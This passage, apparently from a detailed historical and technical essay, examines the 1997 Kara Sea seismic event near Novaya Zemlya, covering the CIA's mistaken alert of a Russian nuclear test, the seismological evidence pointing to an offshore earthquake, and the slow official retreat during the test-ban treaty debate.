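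The evidence suggests that the first location estimate was already offshore. The Norwegian report gives the offshore coordinates and praises the automatic result for being within a few tens of kilometres of NORSAR's own best estimate. The data centre is also unlikely to have called the signals explosion-like, because its job was to locate events and leave their identification to governments. Ringdal and his co-authors may have attributed to the centre what US agencies concluded from its data. It is also possible that the error ellipse from the first three stations was large enough to touch land. Richards and Kim's remark doesn't exclude this, because the ellipses they discuss may be later ones.

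### The alert of 18 August

AFTAC learned of the event from the data centre and told the CIA about it on Monday 18 August. The agency's analysts saw several coincidences. The site had been active on the same day, some of the signals looked like those of past tests, and the event had occurred close to 5 a.m. local time, which seemed to fit the pattern of earlier tests taking place on the hour. The last point was weak, since the event occurred at 02:11 GMT, eleven minutes past the hour.

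The CIA called an emergency meeting of the Nuclear Test Intelligence Committee, a group of about ten specialists from different agencies. The committee discarded the signals from the Russian and Swedish stations on the grounds that their sensors were not properly calibrated. It concluded from the remaining data that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site.

According to van der Vink and colleagues, the remaining data were so ambiguous because the test site and the epicentre are almost equally far from the FINES array at Lahti in Finland, which the United States used to monitor the site. The delay between P and S waves there was therefore nearly the same as for the Soviet test of October 1990, and analysts inferred that the new signal came from the same place. But a delay at one station gives only a distance, so the event could have been anywhere on a circle around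 Lahti that passes through both the test site and the Kara Sea.

Norilsk could have resolved the ambiguity because it lies on the other side of Novaya Zemlya. The Kara Sea location is roughly 90 km closer to Norilsk than the test site is. P waves at these distances travel at about 8 km per second, so an event at sea would reach Norilsk about ten seconds earlier, relative to Lahti, than one at the site. Analysts can usually time the arrival of a reasonably clear P wave to well within ten seconds.

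Whether the committee had good reason to discard the station depends on what was wrong with the calibration. If nobody knew how strongly the sensor responded to ground motion, its amplitudes would give an unreliable magnitude, but its arrival times would still help locate the event. If the doubt was about wave speeds along the path to Norilsk, the arrival time was less certain, but the committee could have kept the reading and allowed for a larger error. Removing the station left only stations to the west, and the error ellipse then covered both the epicentre and the test site.

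The committee still considered the right answer more likely. But the officials who wrote the alert for policymakers made two further mistakes, which they later told Smith they could not explain. They wrote that the event was definitely at the test site, when the committee had concluded only that it could have been. They also gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test on the island instead of the most probable location at sea.

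These mistakes made each other harder to notice because the alert's text and coordinates agreed. If only one mistake had been made, a careful reader might have noticed a conflict, such as coordinates on the island alongside a statement that the event was probably offshore. One policymaker who received the alert recalled that it expressed "very high confidence" in an explosion right at Novaya Zemlya. The easiest way to catch the error would have been to compare the alert with the data centre's own location for the event.

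### How much the site activity should have counted

The analysts were right to take the satellite images into account. In the odds rule, the images belong in the prior. They should raise it less if the site often looks the same when Russia is not about to conduct a nuclear test.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the odds that a small event near Novaya Zemlya is a test are 1 to 100 before anyone looks at the images, and that activity like that of August 1997 accompanies 90% of tests. If the site looks that way on only 1% of other days, the likelihood ratio is 90 and the odds rise to 90 to 100, or almost even. If permitted experiments make it look that way on 30% of other days, the ratio is only 3 and the odds rise to 3 to 100.

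The higher rate seems more realistic for the summer of 1997. The site had been busy for months, Russia had acknowledged a permitted experiment there the year before, and the United States was preparing similar experiments in Nevada. An analyst who considered only past nuclear tests, all of which predated the ban, would have estimated too low a rate.

The coincidence was also less unlikely than it may seem. Sykes counted five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya in eleven years, roughly one every two years. At that rate, the chance of an earthquake is about 0.4% in any three days and about 11% in any three months. The three-month figure is fairer, because an earthquake on any day of that busy summer would have looked suspicious. The same coincidence could have happened to the Americans. Van der Vink and colleagues report that seismometers recorded four earthquakes at the Nevada test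 site on the day of the second subcritical experiment there.

Analysts must also avoid counting the images twice. Harold Smith, an assistant to the secretary of defense, thought the site activity had left the intelligence community "leaning forward and spring-loaded" to conclude that Russia had tested. If analysts judge an unclear seismogram to be explosion-like because the images led them to expect an explosion, combining that judgement with a prior that the images have already raised would make a test seem more likely than the evidence supports.

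The location changes the odds much more than the images do, but it can be wrong. For the 1996 event, two errors together could have moved the estimate by about 110 km. Suppose software would mislocate a test at the site by 100 km or more 1% of the time, and analysts who had reviewed the signals would do so 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of earthquakes near the islands are at least 100 km from the site. The likelihood ratio of a test to an earthquake is then 1/90 for an automatic location that far away and 1/900 for a reviewed one. The reviewed result replaces the automatic one, because both use many of the same signals.

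The coordinates in the alert would instead have raised the odds of a test. If analysts correctly place 90% of tests at the site, and 2% of earthquakes also appear there, a location at the site is 45 times as likely for a test as for an earthquake. The table shows the resulting odds of a nuclear test at the site.

| Evidence | Site looks active on 1% of days without a test | Site looks active on 30% of days without a test |
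|---|---|---|
| Before the satellite images | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 |
| Images only | 90 to 100 | 3 to 100 |
| Images and automatic location at sea | 1 to 100 | 1 to 3,000 |
| Images and reviewed location at sea | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 30,000 |
| Images and coordinates in the alert | about 40 to 1 | about 4 to 3 |

In this example, replacing the automatic location with the coordinates of an old test multiplies the odds by about 4,000, while disagreement about the satellite images changes them by a factor of only 30. A policymaker who trusted the alert could therefore reasonably have believed that Russia had probably tested, even after allowing generously for permitted experiments.

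The calculation covers only a test at the site. A nuclear explosion under the Kara Sea would also fit the offshore location, but images of work on an island more than 100 km away would not make one more likely. The water at the epicentre is around 400 metres deep, and Richards and Kim did not consider a test there credible without other evidence. Officials told Smith that by October US intelligence had looked for underwater blast sounds, unusual radioactivity and drilling, and found none.

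### Protests and a message from Norway

On 20 August, the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, held an interagency meeting on the event. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, and the senior US diplomat in Moscow delivered a similar one to the Foreign Ministry.

Accounts differ on how far these protests went. Van der Vink and colleagues write that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told Russia that a probable underground nuclear explosion had taken place at the test site. Robert Bell, who was responsible for defence programmes at the NSC, insisted that the United States "never accused Russia of having conducted a nuclear test". His account, in the Arms Control Association's *The Issues Behind the CTB Treaty Ratification Debate*, is that American diplomats told Moscow the information could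 suggest a test but that other interpretations were possible. Although the word "probable" leaves room for another explanation, a formal protest about a probable nuclear explosion is effectively an accusation, especially when it concerns a treaty the other government has signed.

The charge could also have affected American testing. Bell explained that a 1992 law had banned US nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another state tested. A confirmed Russian explosion would have lifted that ban, and a false alarm could have weakened it.

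On 21 August, Frode Ringdal of NORSAR sent a long fax to Ralph Alewine, director of the Pentagon's Nuclear Treaty Programs Office. Ringdal was fairly confident that the event had occurred at sea, at least 100 km from the test site. NORSAR had collected records from many stations outside the IMS, including the whole Finnish network. The fax included records from Kevo, a Finnish station near ARCESS, and Ringdal compared them with records of three earlier nuclear tests. Sykes reports that the fax circulated widely.

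Washington therefore had a detailed analysis from a leading specialist on the area one day after its protests. It could have told Moscow that the location was in doubt, or at least changed its planned public statements. The CIA-led committee did not formally begin to back away from its report until about two weeks after the event.

### The leak and the official statement

The NSC had prepared a statement, in case the story leaked, that referred to "a seismic event with explosive characteristics" near the Russian test range. Smith dates its release to 27 August. The next day the *Washington Times* ran a front-page story about a suspected Russian test, in which Alewine used nearly the same words. A Pentagon spokesman repeated them at a briefing on 28 August and added that officials had "reached no conclusions at this point", according to Cerniello's *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian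 Nuclear Test Site*.

The wording only seemed cautious. "In the vicinity" could describe an event 100 km away, but few readers would have imagined one under the sea. "Explosive characteristics" suggested that analysts had found something in the signal that distinguished it from an earthquake. The Pentagon official explained the phrase to the newspaper by saying the waves had been "very sharp", but earthquake waves can be sharp too.

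Other technical details in the story were misleading. Officials gave the newspaper a depth of zero as evidence against an earthquake, but analysts had fixed the depth at zero because they could not calculate it. Pentagon officials also expressed "high confidence" that the event was a nuclear test of between 100 and 1,000 tons. Sykes noted that the data centre's mb of 3.9 was an average from two stations, uncorrected for their usual bias. He compared recordings of the event and the 1986 earthquake from three Scandinavian stations and obtained 3.25. He calculated that an explosion of that magnitude would have had a yield of only about 50 tons, well below what is needed to test the first stage of a modern warhead reliably.

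A Finnish official appeared to confirm the American suspicion. According to McMahon's *Russian Officials Deny Testing Nuclear Weapons*, Hannele Aaltonen of Finland's radiation and nuclear safety centre said the country's Seismological Institute had reported an explosion, not an earthquake. Her agency did not know whether the explosion was nuclear and had found no change in radiation levels in Finland. The Finnish opinion deserved some weight, but it was only partly independent because both countries relied on the same few northern stations.

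Reports conflict on whether Norway suspected a nuclear explosion. Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997) lists Norway among the countries that voiced suspicion, but a US official told the *New York Times* that Britain and Norway had seen the data and had not suspected one. Ringdal's fax supports the second account. Norway may have asked Moscow for an explanation, which a reporter could easily have taken as suspicion.

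On 29 August the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said the information was "not conclusive" and did not rule out an earthquake. But Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, referred that day to "Russia's action" and asked when the administration would get serious about Russian violations. On 30 August the *Washington Times* reported that the suspected test had raised new questions about whether the treaty could be verified.

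### Moscow's answer

Russia denied the test immediately, but its officials gave inconsistent accounts of what was happening at the site. *Russia denies atomic test*, in The Irish Times, reports that a spokesman for the atomic energy ministry said on 28 August that he did not know what seismic activity the Americans were talking about. This was eight days after the protests in Washington and Moscow, so either the Foreign Ministry had not told him or he was avoiding the question.

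Another ministry spokesman, Vladislav Petrov, told the environmental group Bellona that the event was natural and had occurred at the bottom of the Kara Sea (Kudrik, 1997). He put its size at 1 to 2 on the Richter scale, which was far too low. He also said that Russia was working on subcritical tests, but not on Novaya Zemlya.

Mikhailov told the news agency Itar-Tass on 29 August that "an ordinary earthquake" had occurred about 100 km from Novaya Zemlya, but he also said that hydrodynamic experiments were under way at the site. His statement and Petrov's may be compatible if Petrov meant only experiments with fissile material and Mikhailov meant experiments without it. The ministry added in a third statement that no such work was under way at the time of the event.

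Moscow later told Washington privately that the activity consisted of scientific experiments connected with its weapons programme and involved no nuclear fission. The CIA also concluded that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments in mid-August. The claim that no work was under way at the time was misleading about that week, though it may have been true of the exact hour.

Russia's denial was of little use as evidence because it would have denied a test whether or not it had conducted one. Its claim about the location was more useful because others could check it, and it agreed with the data centre's result.

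Neither government had outside witnesses at its experiments. Bell said that the United States had proposed measures to make both test sites more open but had not reached agreement with Russia. That summer the US administration had turned down a suggestion from arms control groups to let international observers monitor its experiments in Nevada.

### The analysts' defence

In a statement of 4 November, which Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty observatory reproduced alongside Smith's articles, the CIA said its analysts had answered within the time policymakers expected for any possible nuclear test. It said these short deadlines forced analysts to rely on existing intelligence and rapid methods. An official who defended the alert to the *Post* said the analysts had tried to be very careful but had given a "fast answer" from partial data.

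This is a reasonable defence of issuing an early judgement. If Russia had tested, the president would have needed to know before the news became public, and some evidence might have been available only for a short time. Richards and Kim, who criticised the government's handling of the event, accepted that officials may have to decide days or weeks before the best data arrive.

Bell said the White House also hurried because it wanted to approach Moscow before a public argument began. Information about the event had appeared on the internet almost immediately, and he expected someone in the government to leak an interpretation of it. That was a good reason to ask Russia for an explanation, but a neutral question would have worked as well as a protest.

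Time pressure doesn't explain the errors in the alert. Writing "could have been" instead of "was", or entering the right coordinates, would have taken no longer. The automatic location was the most useful evidence and the first to arrive, about an hour after the event. According to Smith, the data centre finished its more thorough analysis two days after the event, the same day the CIA sent its alert. Waiting for that analysis would probably have delayed the alert by less than a day.

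## What the seismic records showed

The CIA's alert placed the event of 16 August 1997 at the Novaya Zemlya test site. Seismologists who later analyzed the full set of records all placed it under the Kara Sea, roughly 100 km or more from the test site. They agreed much less about its cause, and some of the people who knew the region best refused for years to call it an earthquake.

### The location

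Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, collected the locations that three data centres had published and added their own, based on new readings from 23 stations. The table also includes NORSAR's estimate, which its analysts checked against independent work by the Kola Regional Seismological Centre in Apatity. The table gives distances from the Soviet test of 24 October 1990, which Asming (1998), in *Monitoring seismic events in the Barents/Kara Sea region*, places at 73.317° N, 54.803° E.

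| Estimate | Latitude | Longitude | Distance from the 1990 test | Area of error ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDC, Reviewed Event Bulletin | 72.65° N | 57.35° E | 110 km | 179 km² |
| USGS | 72.84° N | 57.23° E | 95 km | 963 km² |
| International Seismological Centre | 72.62° N | 56.94° E | 105 km | 358 km² |
| NORSAR | 72.51° N | 57.55° E | 125 km | about 300 km² at most |
| Schweitzer and Kennett | 72.33° N | 57.62° E | 145 km | 238 km² |

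The estimates differ by more than their error ellipses suggest. The PIDC's location is 36.5 km from Schweitzer and Kennett's, although the area of its ellipse is no larger than that of a circle 7.5 km in radius. The PIDC had used P waves from only five stations and left out the S waves, because the standard global model of wave speeds was known to predict S arrivals badly in this region. Leaving out readings that disagree shrinks an ellipse but does not make the location more accurate. Still, an error of 36 km is far too small for the event to have been at the test site.

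The simplest argument against the test site comes from Kevo, a station in northern Finland with the code KEV. The delay between P and S waves at a distance D follows from their speeds:

delay = D × (1/vS − 1/vP)

On this path P waves travel at about 8.1 km per second and S waves at about 4.55, so each kilometre adds 0.220 − 0.123 = 0.097 seconds to the delay between them. Richards and Kim found that the delay at Kevo was about 8 seconds longer for the Kara Sea event than for the 1990 test. Dividing 8 by 0.097 puts the event about 82 km farther away. Their published distances are 1,127 km for the event and 1,048 km for the test, a difference of 79 km.

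The assumed wave speeds hardly affect this comparison, because a 5% error in the 0.097 would change the answer by only 4 km. The reading of the S wave matters more. Schweitzer and Kennett gave their Kevo readings a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds for P and 2.5 seconds for S, which makes the distance uncertain by about 26 km. For the event to have been at the test site, an analyst would have to have misread the delay by about three times that margin.

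The delay at a single station shows only that an event lies somewhere on a circle around it. The US committee went wrong by relying on the station at Lahti alone. In *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, Hartse, a seismologist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, added a second circle around the station KBS on Spitsbergen. The two circles placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km southeast of the test site.

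The measurement from Amderma, on the Russian coast south of the islands, is even clearer. Amderma was the closest station, at about 320 km, and the S wave arrived there 32.65 seconds after the P wave. The 1990 test was about 460 km from Amderma, so an explosion at that site would have produced a delay of around 46 seconds. Schweitzer and Kennett put the reading errors at 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, far too small to explain the 13-second difference. The Amderma data took some weeks to reach the seismologists, so the officials who protested to Moscow on 20 August did not have it.

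Asming and his co-authors had also tested the regional stations on events with known positions, using a handful of the stations to relocate four Soviet nuclear explosions and the earthquake of 1 August 1986. The new locations were within 5 to 10 km of those calculated from worldwide data.

The location therefore rules out a test at the site but does not identify the source. Richards and Kim went further and argued that the event "must therefore have been an earthquake", because a nuclear test under 400 metres of water was not credible. That argument hardly applies to a conventional charge, which a ship could lower over the side.

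### P and S waves at Kevo and NORSAR

Richards and Kim compared the Kara Sea event with a few nuclear explosions recorded at Kevo, at frequencies up to 10 hertz, and found that its P/S ratio was lower, as expected for an earthquake. Sykes reports that British seismologists got a similar result at Kevo and at another Finnish station. Hartse used a larger set of earthquakes and nuclear explosions from northern Eurasia and found that, above 4 hertz, the Kara Sea event fell among the earthquakes and was clearly separate from the explosions.

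Frode Ringdal agreed with the measurement at Kevo. In NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (1997), he showed that between 3 and 5 hertz the event's ratio was much lower than that of the 1990 test, and that the FINES array in Finland recorded a similar difference at lower frequencies. But he called the evidence inconclusive, repeating an objection he had raised about the 1992 event. The explosions in the Kevo comparison had magnitudes between 5.5 and 6.0, so their waves were at least a hundred times as large as those of the Kara Sea event.

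Ringdal had some evidence that an explosion's P/S ratio depends on its size. As far as he knew, NORSAR's large array in southern Norway was the only station at a regional distance with digital records of both large and small tests at Novaya Zemlya. One of its sensors had recorded explosions with magnitudes from 3.8 to 6.0, and their P/S ratio between 1 and 3 hertz rose steadily with magnitude. The difference between explosions of magnitude 4.5 and 5.8 looked much like the difference at Kevo between the Kara Sea event and the 1990 test. If the same trend holds at higher frequencies, a small explosion could produce the low ratio that Richards and Kim attributed to an earthquake.

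Neither side had the data to settle this. Ringdal had records of small nuclear explosions, but only at low frequencies, because NORSAR's array is more than 2,000 km from the test site and almost no S-wave energy above 4 hertz reaches it. Kevo is about half as far away and records the higher frequencies that Richards and Kim used, but neither they nor Ringdal had Kevo records of small nuclear explosions for comparison.

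Ringdal's low-frequency results are a weak guide to how the ratio behaves at higher frequencies, because it separates earthquakes from explosions poorly at low frequencies. He compared the 1986 earthquake with a nuclear test of similar size, held on 9 October 1977, at five of the array's sensors. The earthquake's ratio was slightly lower on average, as expected, but it was higher at one sensor. The ratios also varied much more from sensor to sensor than between the two events, mainly because the rock concentrates P waves at some sensors and spreads them out at others. Ringdal cited a study of Central Asia by Hartse and colleagues in which the ratio worked well at frequencies above 4 hertz and badly at lower ones.

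NORSAR's array added almost no evidence about the Kara Sea event. Ringdal could not find a frequency band in which the S wave stood out from the noise, so he could set only an upper limit on its size. Relative to the P wave, it was probably weaker than the S wave of the 1986 earthquake. That would suggest an explosion, but the array does not distinguish explosions from earthquakes well.

Ringdal (1998), in *Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region*, raised a second objection, that the path the waves take can affect the P/S ratio. On 4 September 1972 the array recorded a nuclear explosion on the Kola Peninsula from about 10 degrees away, roughly the distance from the Kara Sea event to Kevo. Between 3 and 5 hertz, the P/S ratios at two groups of sensors less than 30 km apart differed by a factor of about 4. Ringdal concluded that a difference of a factor of 4 or less at a single station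 cannot separate an earthquake from an explosion. This applies to Kevo because the Kara Sea event was more than 100 km from the explosions in the comparison, and moving the source can change the path as much as moving the station.

Asming describes an even more extreme case, an event near Bear Island, between Norway and Spitsbergen, on 18 April 1998. The Spitsbergen array, 470 km away, recorded no visible S wave in any frequency band, but ARCESS, 670 km away, recorded strong S waves. An analyst with only one of these records could have taken the event for an explosion or an earthquake, depending on which record it was.

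However, the Bear Island example does not explain the result at Kevo, because a path that absorbs S waves can make an earthquake look like an explosion, and the Kara Sea event had strong S waves. The path could explain the event's low P/S ratio only if the P waves reached Kevo unusually weak or the S waves unusually strong. The British result from a second Finnish station makes this less likely. The possible effect of an explosion's size is a more serious objection because it would apply at every station.

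In 1998 Ringdal's group wrote that analysts should not rely on the P/S ratio in this region even at high frequencies, but they later became somewhat more favourable to the method. *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination* (Ringdal, Kremenetskaya and Asming, 2002) says that the ratio at 6 to 8 hertz "shows promise", although it would first need extensive calibration in the region. On this evidence, the ratio at Kevo makes an earthquake more likely, but nobody can say by how much without records of small explosions at the same frequencies.

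### A second event and missing surface waves

A second event, of magnitude 2.6, occurred at the same place at 06:19 GMT, a little more than four hours after the main one. The PIDC did not list it because too few stations had detected it. NORSAR found it by checking the Spitsbergen records by eye, and analysts then picked out its P and S waves at Kevo. When the Amderma data arrived, they showed two sets of waves that were nearly identical except that one was about ten times larger. The match means the two sources were very close together and probably of the same kind.

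Richards and Kim regarded the second event as an aftershock, and so as further evidence of an earthquake. They pointed out that aftershocks often follow earthquakes, whereas any that followed a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. An underground explosion can also produce a later signal when its cavity collapses, but that signal should not be a small copy of the first, because the rock falls inwards instead of being pushed outwards.

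NORSAR gave the second event less weight. Its analysts thought that several aftershocks would be perhaps the best possible sign of an earthquake, but a careful search of the next two weeks found no others. Two explosions at the same spot could also produce a single repeat. Sykes reports that once the offshore location became clear, some people suggested that two nuclear devices had been placed in holes in the seabed beforehand. The second event doesn't rule this out, but it complicates the explosion theory, because someone would have had to fire two charges of very different sizes in the same place four hours apart, for no obvious reason.

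Comparing mb with Ms did not help identify the event because NORSAR found no Rayleigh waves from it. Under the standard formula, an earthquake with an Ms of 3.5 would move the ground by about 700 nanometres at Kevo's distance, and one with an Ms of 2.5 by about 70. Without an upper limit on Ms, nobody can tell which of these the noise would have hidden. NORSAR recommended calculating such limits in future cases. ARCESS might have detected the waves, as it had for the 1995 event of similar size and distance, but it was out of action from 8 June to 29 August.

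### How deep was it?

A reliable depth estimate would have been the best evidence against an explosion, but nobody had one in 1997. Sykes thought the data fit a source at any depth down to 30 km. NORSAR found that a deeper source fit the arrival times better, but did not trust its readings or its model of wave speeds enough to rely on this.

Schweitzer and Kennett reanalyzed the event using 23 P-wave and 13 S-wave readings. They checked the original records wherever they could and found at least one mistake. The PIDC's bulletin listed an S wave at Arti, a station in the Urals, about 21 seconds out of place, but they could find no such wave there in the original record.

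They then calculated the location with two methods. One starts from a guess and improves it step by step, which is fast but can settle on a wrong location. The other tries positions throughout a large volume, in this case down to a depth of 120 km, and concentrates on those that fit best. With standard global models of wave speeds, both methods typically left errors of about 5 seconds in the arrival times. The step-by-step method also alternated between a source in the middle of the crust and one below it.

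Models made for the Barents Sea region worked better, but no single one fitted all the S waves, which travelled more slowly to Scandinavia and Finland than to Spitsbergen and Siberia. Schweitzer and Kennett therefore used a separate model for each group of paths. This reduced the typical error to about 1.3 seconds and gave a depth of 17.6 km, with a standard deviation of 5.2 km. When they started the calculation from depths of 0, 10, 20 and 30 km, it ended between 15 and 20 km every time. They concluded that the event could not have been shallower than 10 km.

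This result depends heavily on one station, Amderma. With either the P or the S reading from Amderma left out, the remaining data could no longer determine the depth. The effect of depth is also small. With typical wave speeds, moving the source from the surface to 20 km down shortens the delay at Amderma by a little over one second. The S wave took 78 seconds to get there, so an error of about 2% in its assumed speed would have a similar effect, and the two regional models differ by more than that.

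However, none of the models gave a shallow source. With the full set of readings, every combination of model and method put it at about 16 km or deeper, and some put it below 30 km. The 1986 earthquake, about 65 km from NORSAR's location for the 1997 event, was at a similar depth, which Marshall and colleagues estimated at 24 km. Seismologists often attribute earthquakes this deep in the crust to the slow rebound of the land since the ice sheets of the last glaciation melted.

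*Comparison of Location Procedures* (Schweitzer and Kennett, 2007), the journal version of the study, concluded more cautiously that the source was "most likely an earthquake" at a depth of about 10 to 30 km. It also warned that data centres' error ellipses can make a location look more precise than it is. The same is true of the paper's own depth estimate, because its standard deviation does not allow for a wrong choice of model.

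### Explosions, hulls and volcanoes

In November 1997 the CIA announced that the event was not a nuclear explosion but did not decide between an earthquake and some other explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). A conventional explosion at sea is the most serious alternative to an earthquake because it would need neither a shaft nor a drilling rig.

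The size of the event doesn't rule out an explosion in the water. Sykes calculated that such an explosion would have needed a yield of only about 10 tons, because water transfers blast energy into seismic waves very efficiently. That is much more than oil companies use to search for petroleum, but a navy could set off a charge that large.

In rock, a conventional charge might have to be much larger than the 50 tons he estimated for a nuclear test. Ringdal's 1998 list of events puts the chemical explosion of August 1987 at 974 tons, but its magnitude was only 3.2. Presumably much of its energy never entered the surrounding rock as seismic waves.

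An explosion in deep water should leave a recognisable trace. The hot gas forms a bubble that expands, collapses under the pressure of the water and expands again, sending out a new pulse each time. The standard formula for the time between pulses is

T = 2.1 × W^(1/3) / (d + 10)^(5/6)

where T is in seconds, W is the weight of TNT in kilograms and d is the depth in metres. For 10 tons at 400 metres, T is about 0.3 seconds. Repeated pulses at that interval would produce peaks about 3 hertz apart in the signal's spectrum. Amderma recorded the event clearly from 1 to 20 hertz, a wide enough range to show several such peaks, but Schweitzer and Kennett found no sign of bubble pulses in the records.

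This test would miss a charge fired close to the surface, because its gas would break through into the air before the bubble could collapse. But such a charge would waste much of its energy, so it would need to be larger to produce the same signal. The strong S waves recorded at Kevo are also hard to explain by any explosion in the water. Water cannot carry shear waves, so the S waves would have to form where the blast struck the seabed, and they would probably be weak.

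Another suggestion was that water pressure had crushed the hull of a sunken submarine. The energy released is roughly the pressure multiplied by the volume of air inside. At 400 metres, an air-filled hull of 5,000 cubic metres would release about as much energy as 5 tons of TNT. This is not far below Sykes's figure for an explosion in the water, so the collapse of a large hull might just have released enough energy. If two compartments gave way four hours apart, that could also explain the second event.

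The rest of the theory is much weaker. A hull that fills with water as it sinks has no air left to compress, and if a hull was strong enough to reach the bottom intact, something would have to make it fail later. A collapse, like an explosion in the water, would not produce S waves directly. It would also have to happen at or above the seabed, which conflicts with the calculated depth.

Someone at a Pentagon press briefing proposed an underwater volcanic eruption as the cause. Sykes dismissed this because the area's last major geological event, apart from glacial activity, took place more than 250 million years ago.

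He also mentions a theory that Russia fired a small nuclear device at the test site immediately after the earthquake, so that the earthquake's waves would hide it. Under this theory the main event was natural, so evidence about its source cannot refute the theory. But because nobody can predict the time of an earthquake, the testers would have needed a device ready to fire and a way to react within minutes. An earthquake of magnitude 3.5 would also have given them very little cover.

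### How strong the earthquake verdict is

Sykes wrote in late 1997 that a strong consensus for an earthquake had formed among experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada, but he overstated the agreement in Norway. In November 1997, NORSAR reported that the offshore location suggested an earthquake but that the data did not allow a firm conclusion. In 1998, Ringdal and his Norwegian and Russian co-authors disagreed with colleagues who claimed to have identified the source, and wrote that its type "remains unresolved". They added that no seismological evidence identified it as an explosion either.

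The dissenters were applying a standard of proof that few events of magnitude 3.5 anywhere could meet. In 1997 NORSAR had called the 1986 event the only confirmed earthquake near Novaya Zemlya. A year later Ringdal's paper called even that one a "presumed earthquake", despite the British study of its depth and fault motion.

In 1998, Johannes Schweitzer and his co-authors called the source unresolved. His later work with Kennett provided the missing depth estimate, and he concluded that the event was most likely an earthquake. His change of mind deserves some weight because he knew the objections to the P/S evidence and based his new view on depth instead. The depth estimate relies on arrival times and the P/S ratio on the strength of the waves, so an error in one would not normally cause an error in the other.

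Although the region is still quiet, an earthquake under the Kara Sea also seems less remarkable now than it did in 1997. Novaya Zemlya itself had a magnitude 3 event in February 2002 and an earthquake in October 2010. In *Earthquake catalog (refined and unified) of the western sector* of the Russian Arctic, Morozov and Vaganova recalculated the region's earthquakes from 1908 to 2020, including recent ones in areas that earlier networks could not monitor in detail.

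The seismic records rule out a nuclear test at the Novaya Zemlya site, because that source would require large errors at several stations in different directions. An earthquake is very likely, though the evidence is weaker than for the 1986 event. A conventional explosion at sea remains possible, but only if the depth calculated from the Amderma readings is wrong by at least 10 km and someone fired two charges in the same place without leaving a bubble pulse in the records.

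## The official retreat and the treaty debate, 1997 to 2012

By early September 1997, US government specialists had placed the Kara Sea event offshore and concluded that it was separate from the work at the Novaya Zemlya test site. The White House took another two months to drop the claim that the event might have been a nuclear explosion. Meanwhile, President Clinton sent the test-ban treaty to the Senate, and both sides in the ratification debate began to cite the event.

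### Two months of doubt

The Air Force centre AFTAC completed a classified study on 4 September. Nilsen (1997), writing for Bellona, reports that AFTAC located the event about 130 km southeast of the test site and judged it most likely a small earthquake. At about the same time, the Nuclear Test Intelligence Committee, which had met before the mistaken alert of 18 August, produced a new classified report. According to Smith, the committee now agreed that the event had occurred at sea and had nothing to do with the activity at the site. On 11 September, British government scientists told the Pentagon that the event's location and mechanism resembled those of the 1986 earthquake.

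The public position hardly changed. A White House official confirmed the main points of the Air Force study to reporters but said the government had reached no conclusion. Sykes complained that senior officials were still calling the event ambiguous on 22 September, the day Clinton submitted the treaty.

That month Robert North, the director of the prototype data centre in Arlington, was due to present its analysis at a scientific meeting in Orlando. His unclassified paper included a statement that the event was most likely an earthquake. Defense Department officials objected to making it public, and the department withdrew the talk at the last minute. The official who made that decision told Smith that nobody had vetted the paper in time, but others privately called the withdrawal censorship.

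By October officials were contradicting one another in the press. Harold Smith of the Pentagon said he personally thought the event was an earthquake. Eugene Herrin, who had chaired the military's main seismological advisory panel for 15 years, said that "it was not an ambiguous event" and that "somebody jumped the gun". But on 17 October Robert Bell of the National Security Council said the government's technical assessment was that the event was "more likely than not explosive in nature". Three days later, at a press conference whose transcript the Arms Control Association published, Bell called the evidence "somewhat of an enigma" and said nobody could rule out either an earthquake or an explosion.

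Bell's first statement conflicted with what the CIA believed. Intelligence officials told Smith that the agency had no evidence of an explosion but hesitated to call the event an earthquake because it had so little data on earlier earthquakes in the area.

### The CIA statement of 4 November

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked four outsiders to review the evidence. They were Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA; Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who sat on the president's intelligence advisory board; Roger Hagengruber, a vice president of Sandia National Laboratory; and Herrin. The declassified documents that Richelson collected include their review, dated 24 October, and the memo Tenet wrote when he forwarded it four days later.

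The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) gave the result on 4 November. The agency marked the statement for use in response to questions, so it was meant for reporters who asked. It contained three findings:

- Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August.
- The seismic event was under the Kara Sea, "almost certainly" had no connection with those experiments, and was not nuclear.
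- On the seismic data, experts "cannot say with certainty" whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

The statement defended the speed of the analysts' response but did not mention the errors in the August alert. It added that the two incidents showed how hard it is to identify weapons experiments or tests of very low yield.

Herrin had told the *Washington Post* "It's an earthquake" only days before the panel finished. His remark doesn't strictly contradict the third finding, because he could be convinced that the event was an earthquake and still accept that the seismic data didn't prove it. But readers couldn't tell from the panel's statement that its seismologist considered the matter clear.

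The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* called the panel's failure to name an earthquake inexplicable. That is too harsh, since NORSAR, which knew the region better than anyone in Washington, also declined that month to reach a firm conclusion. The remark about very low yields was more misleading. The CIA presented the weapons experiments and the seismic event as one problem, but they illustrate separate problems, since the experiments produced no known seismic signal and the event was not a weapons test.

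### Why the charge was hard to withdraw

The committee raised the alarm because the event could have been at the test site, but the CIA would rule out a Russian explosion only if it had proof of an earthquake. "We like our judgment to be based on positive evidence," an intelligence official told Smith. Few events of this size yield such proof. In *Aftershocks From the Novaya Zemlya Earthquake*, Keeny pointed out that more than 50 events at least as large occur worldwide on an average day. He argued that unresolved cases would soon overwhelm the system unless governments let location, depth and aftershocks settle the question where they could.

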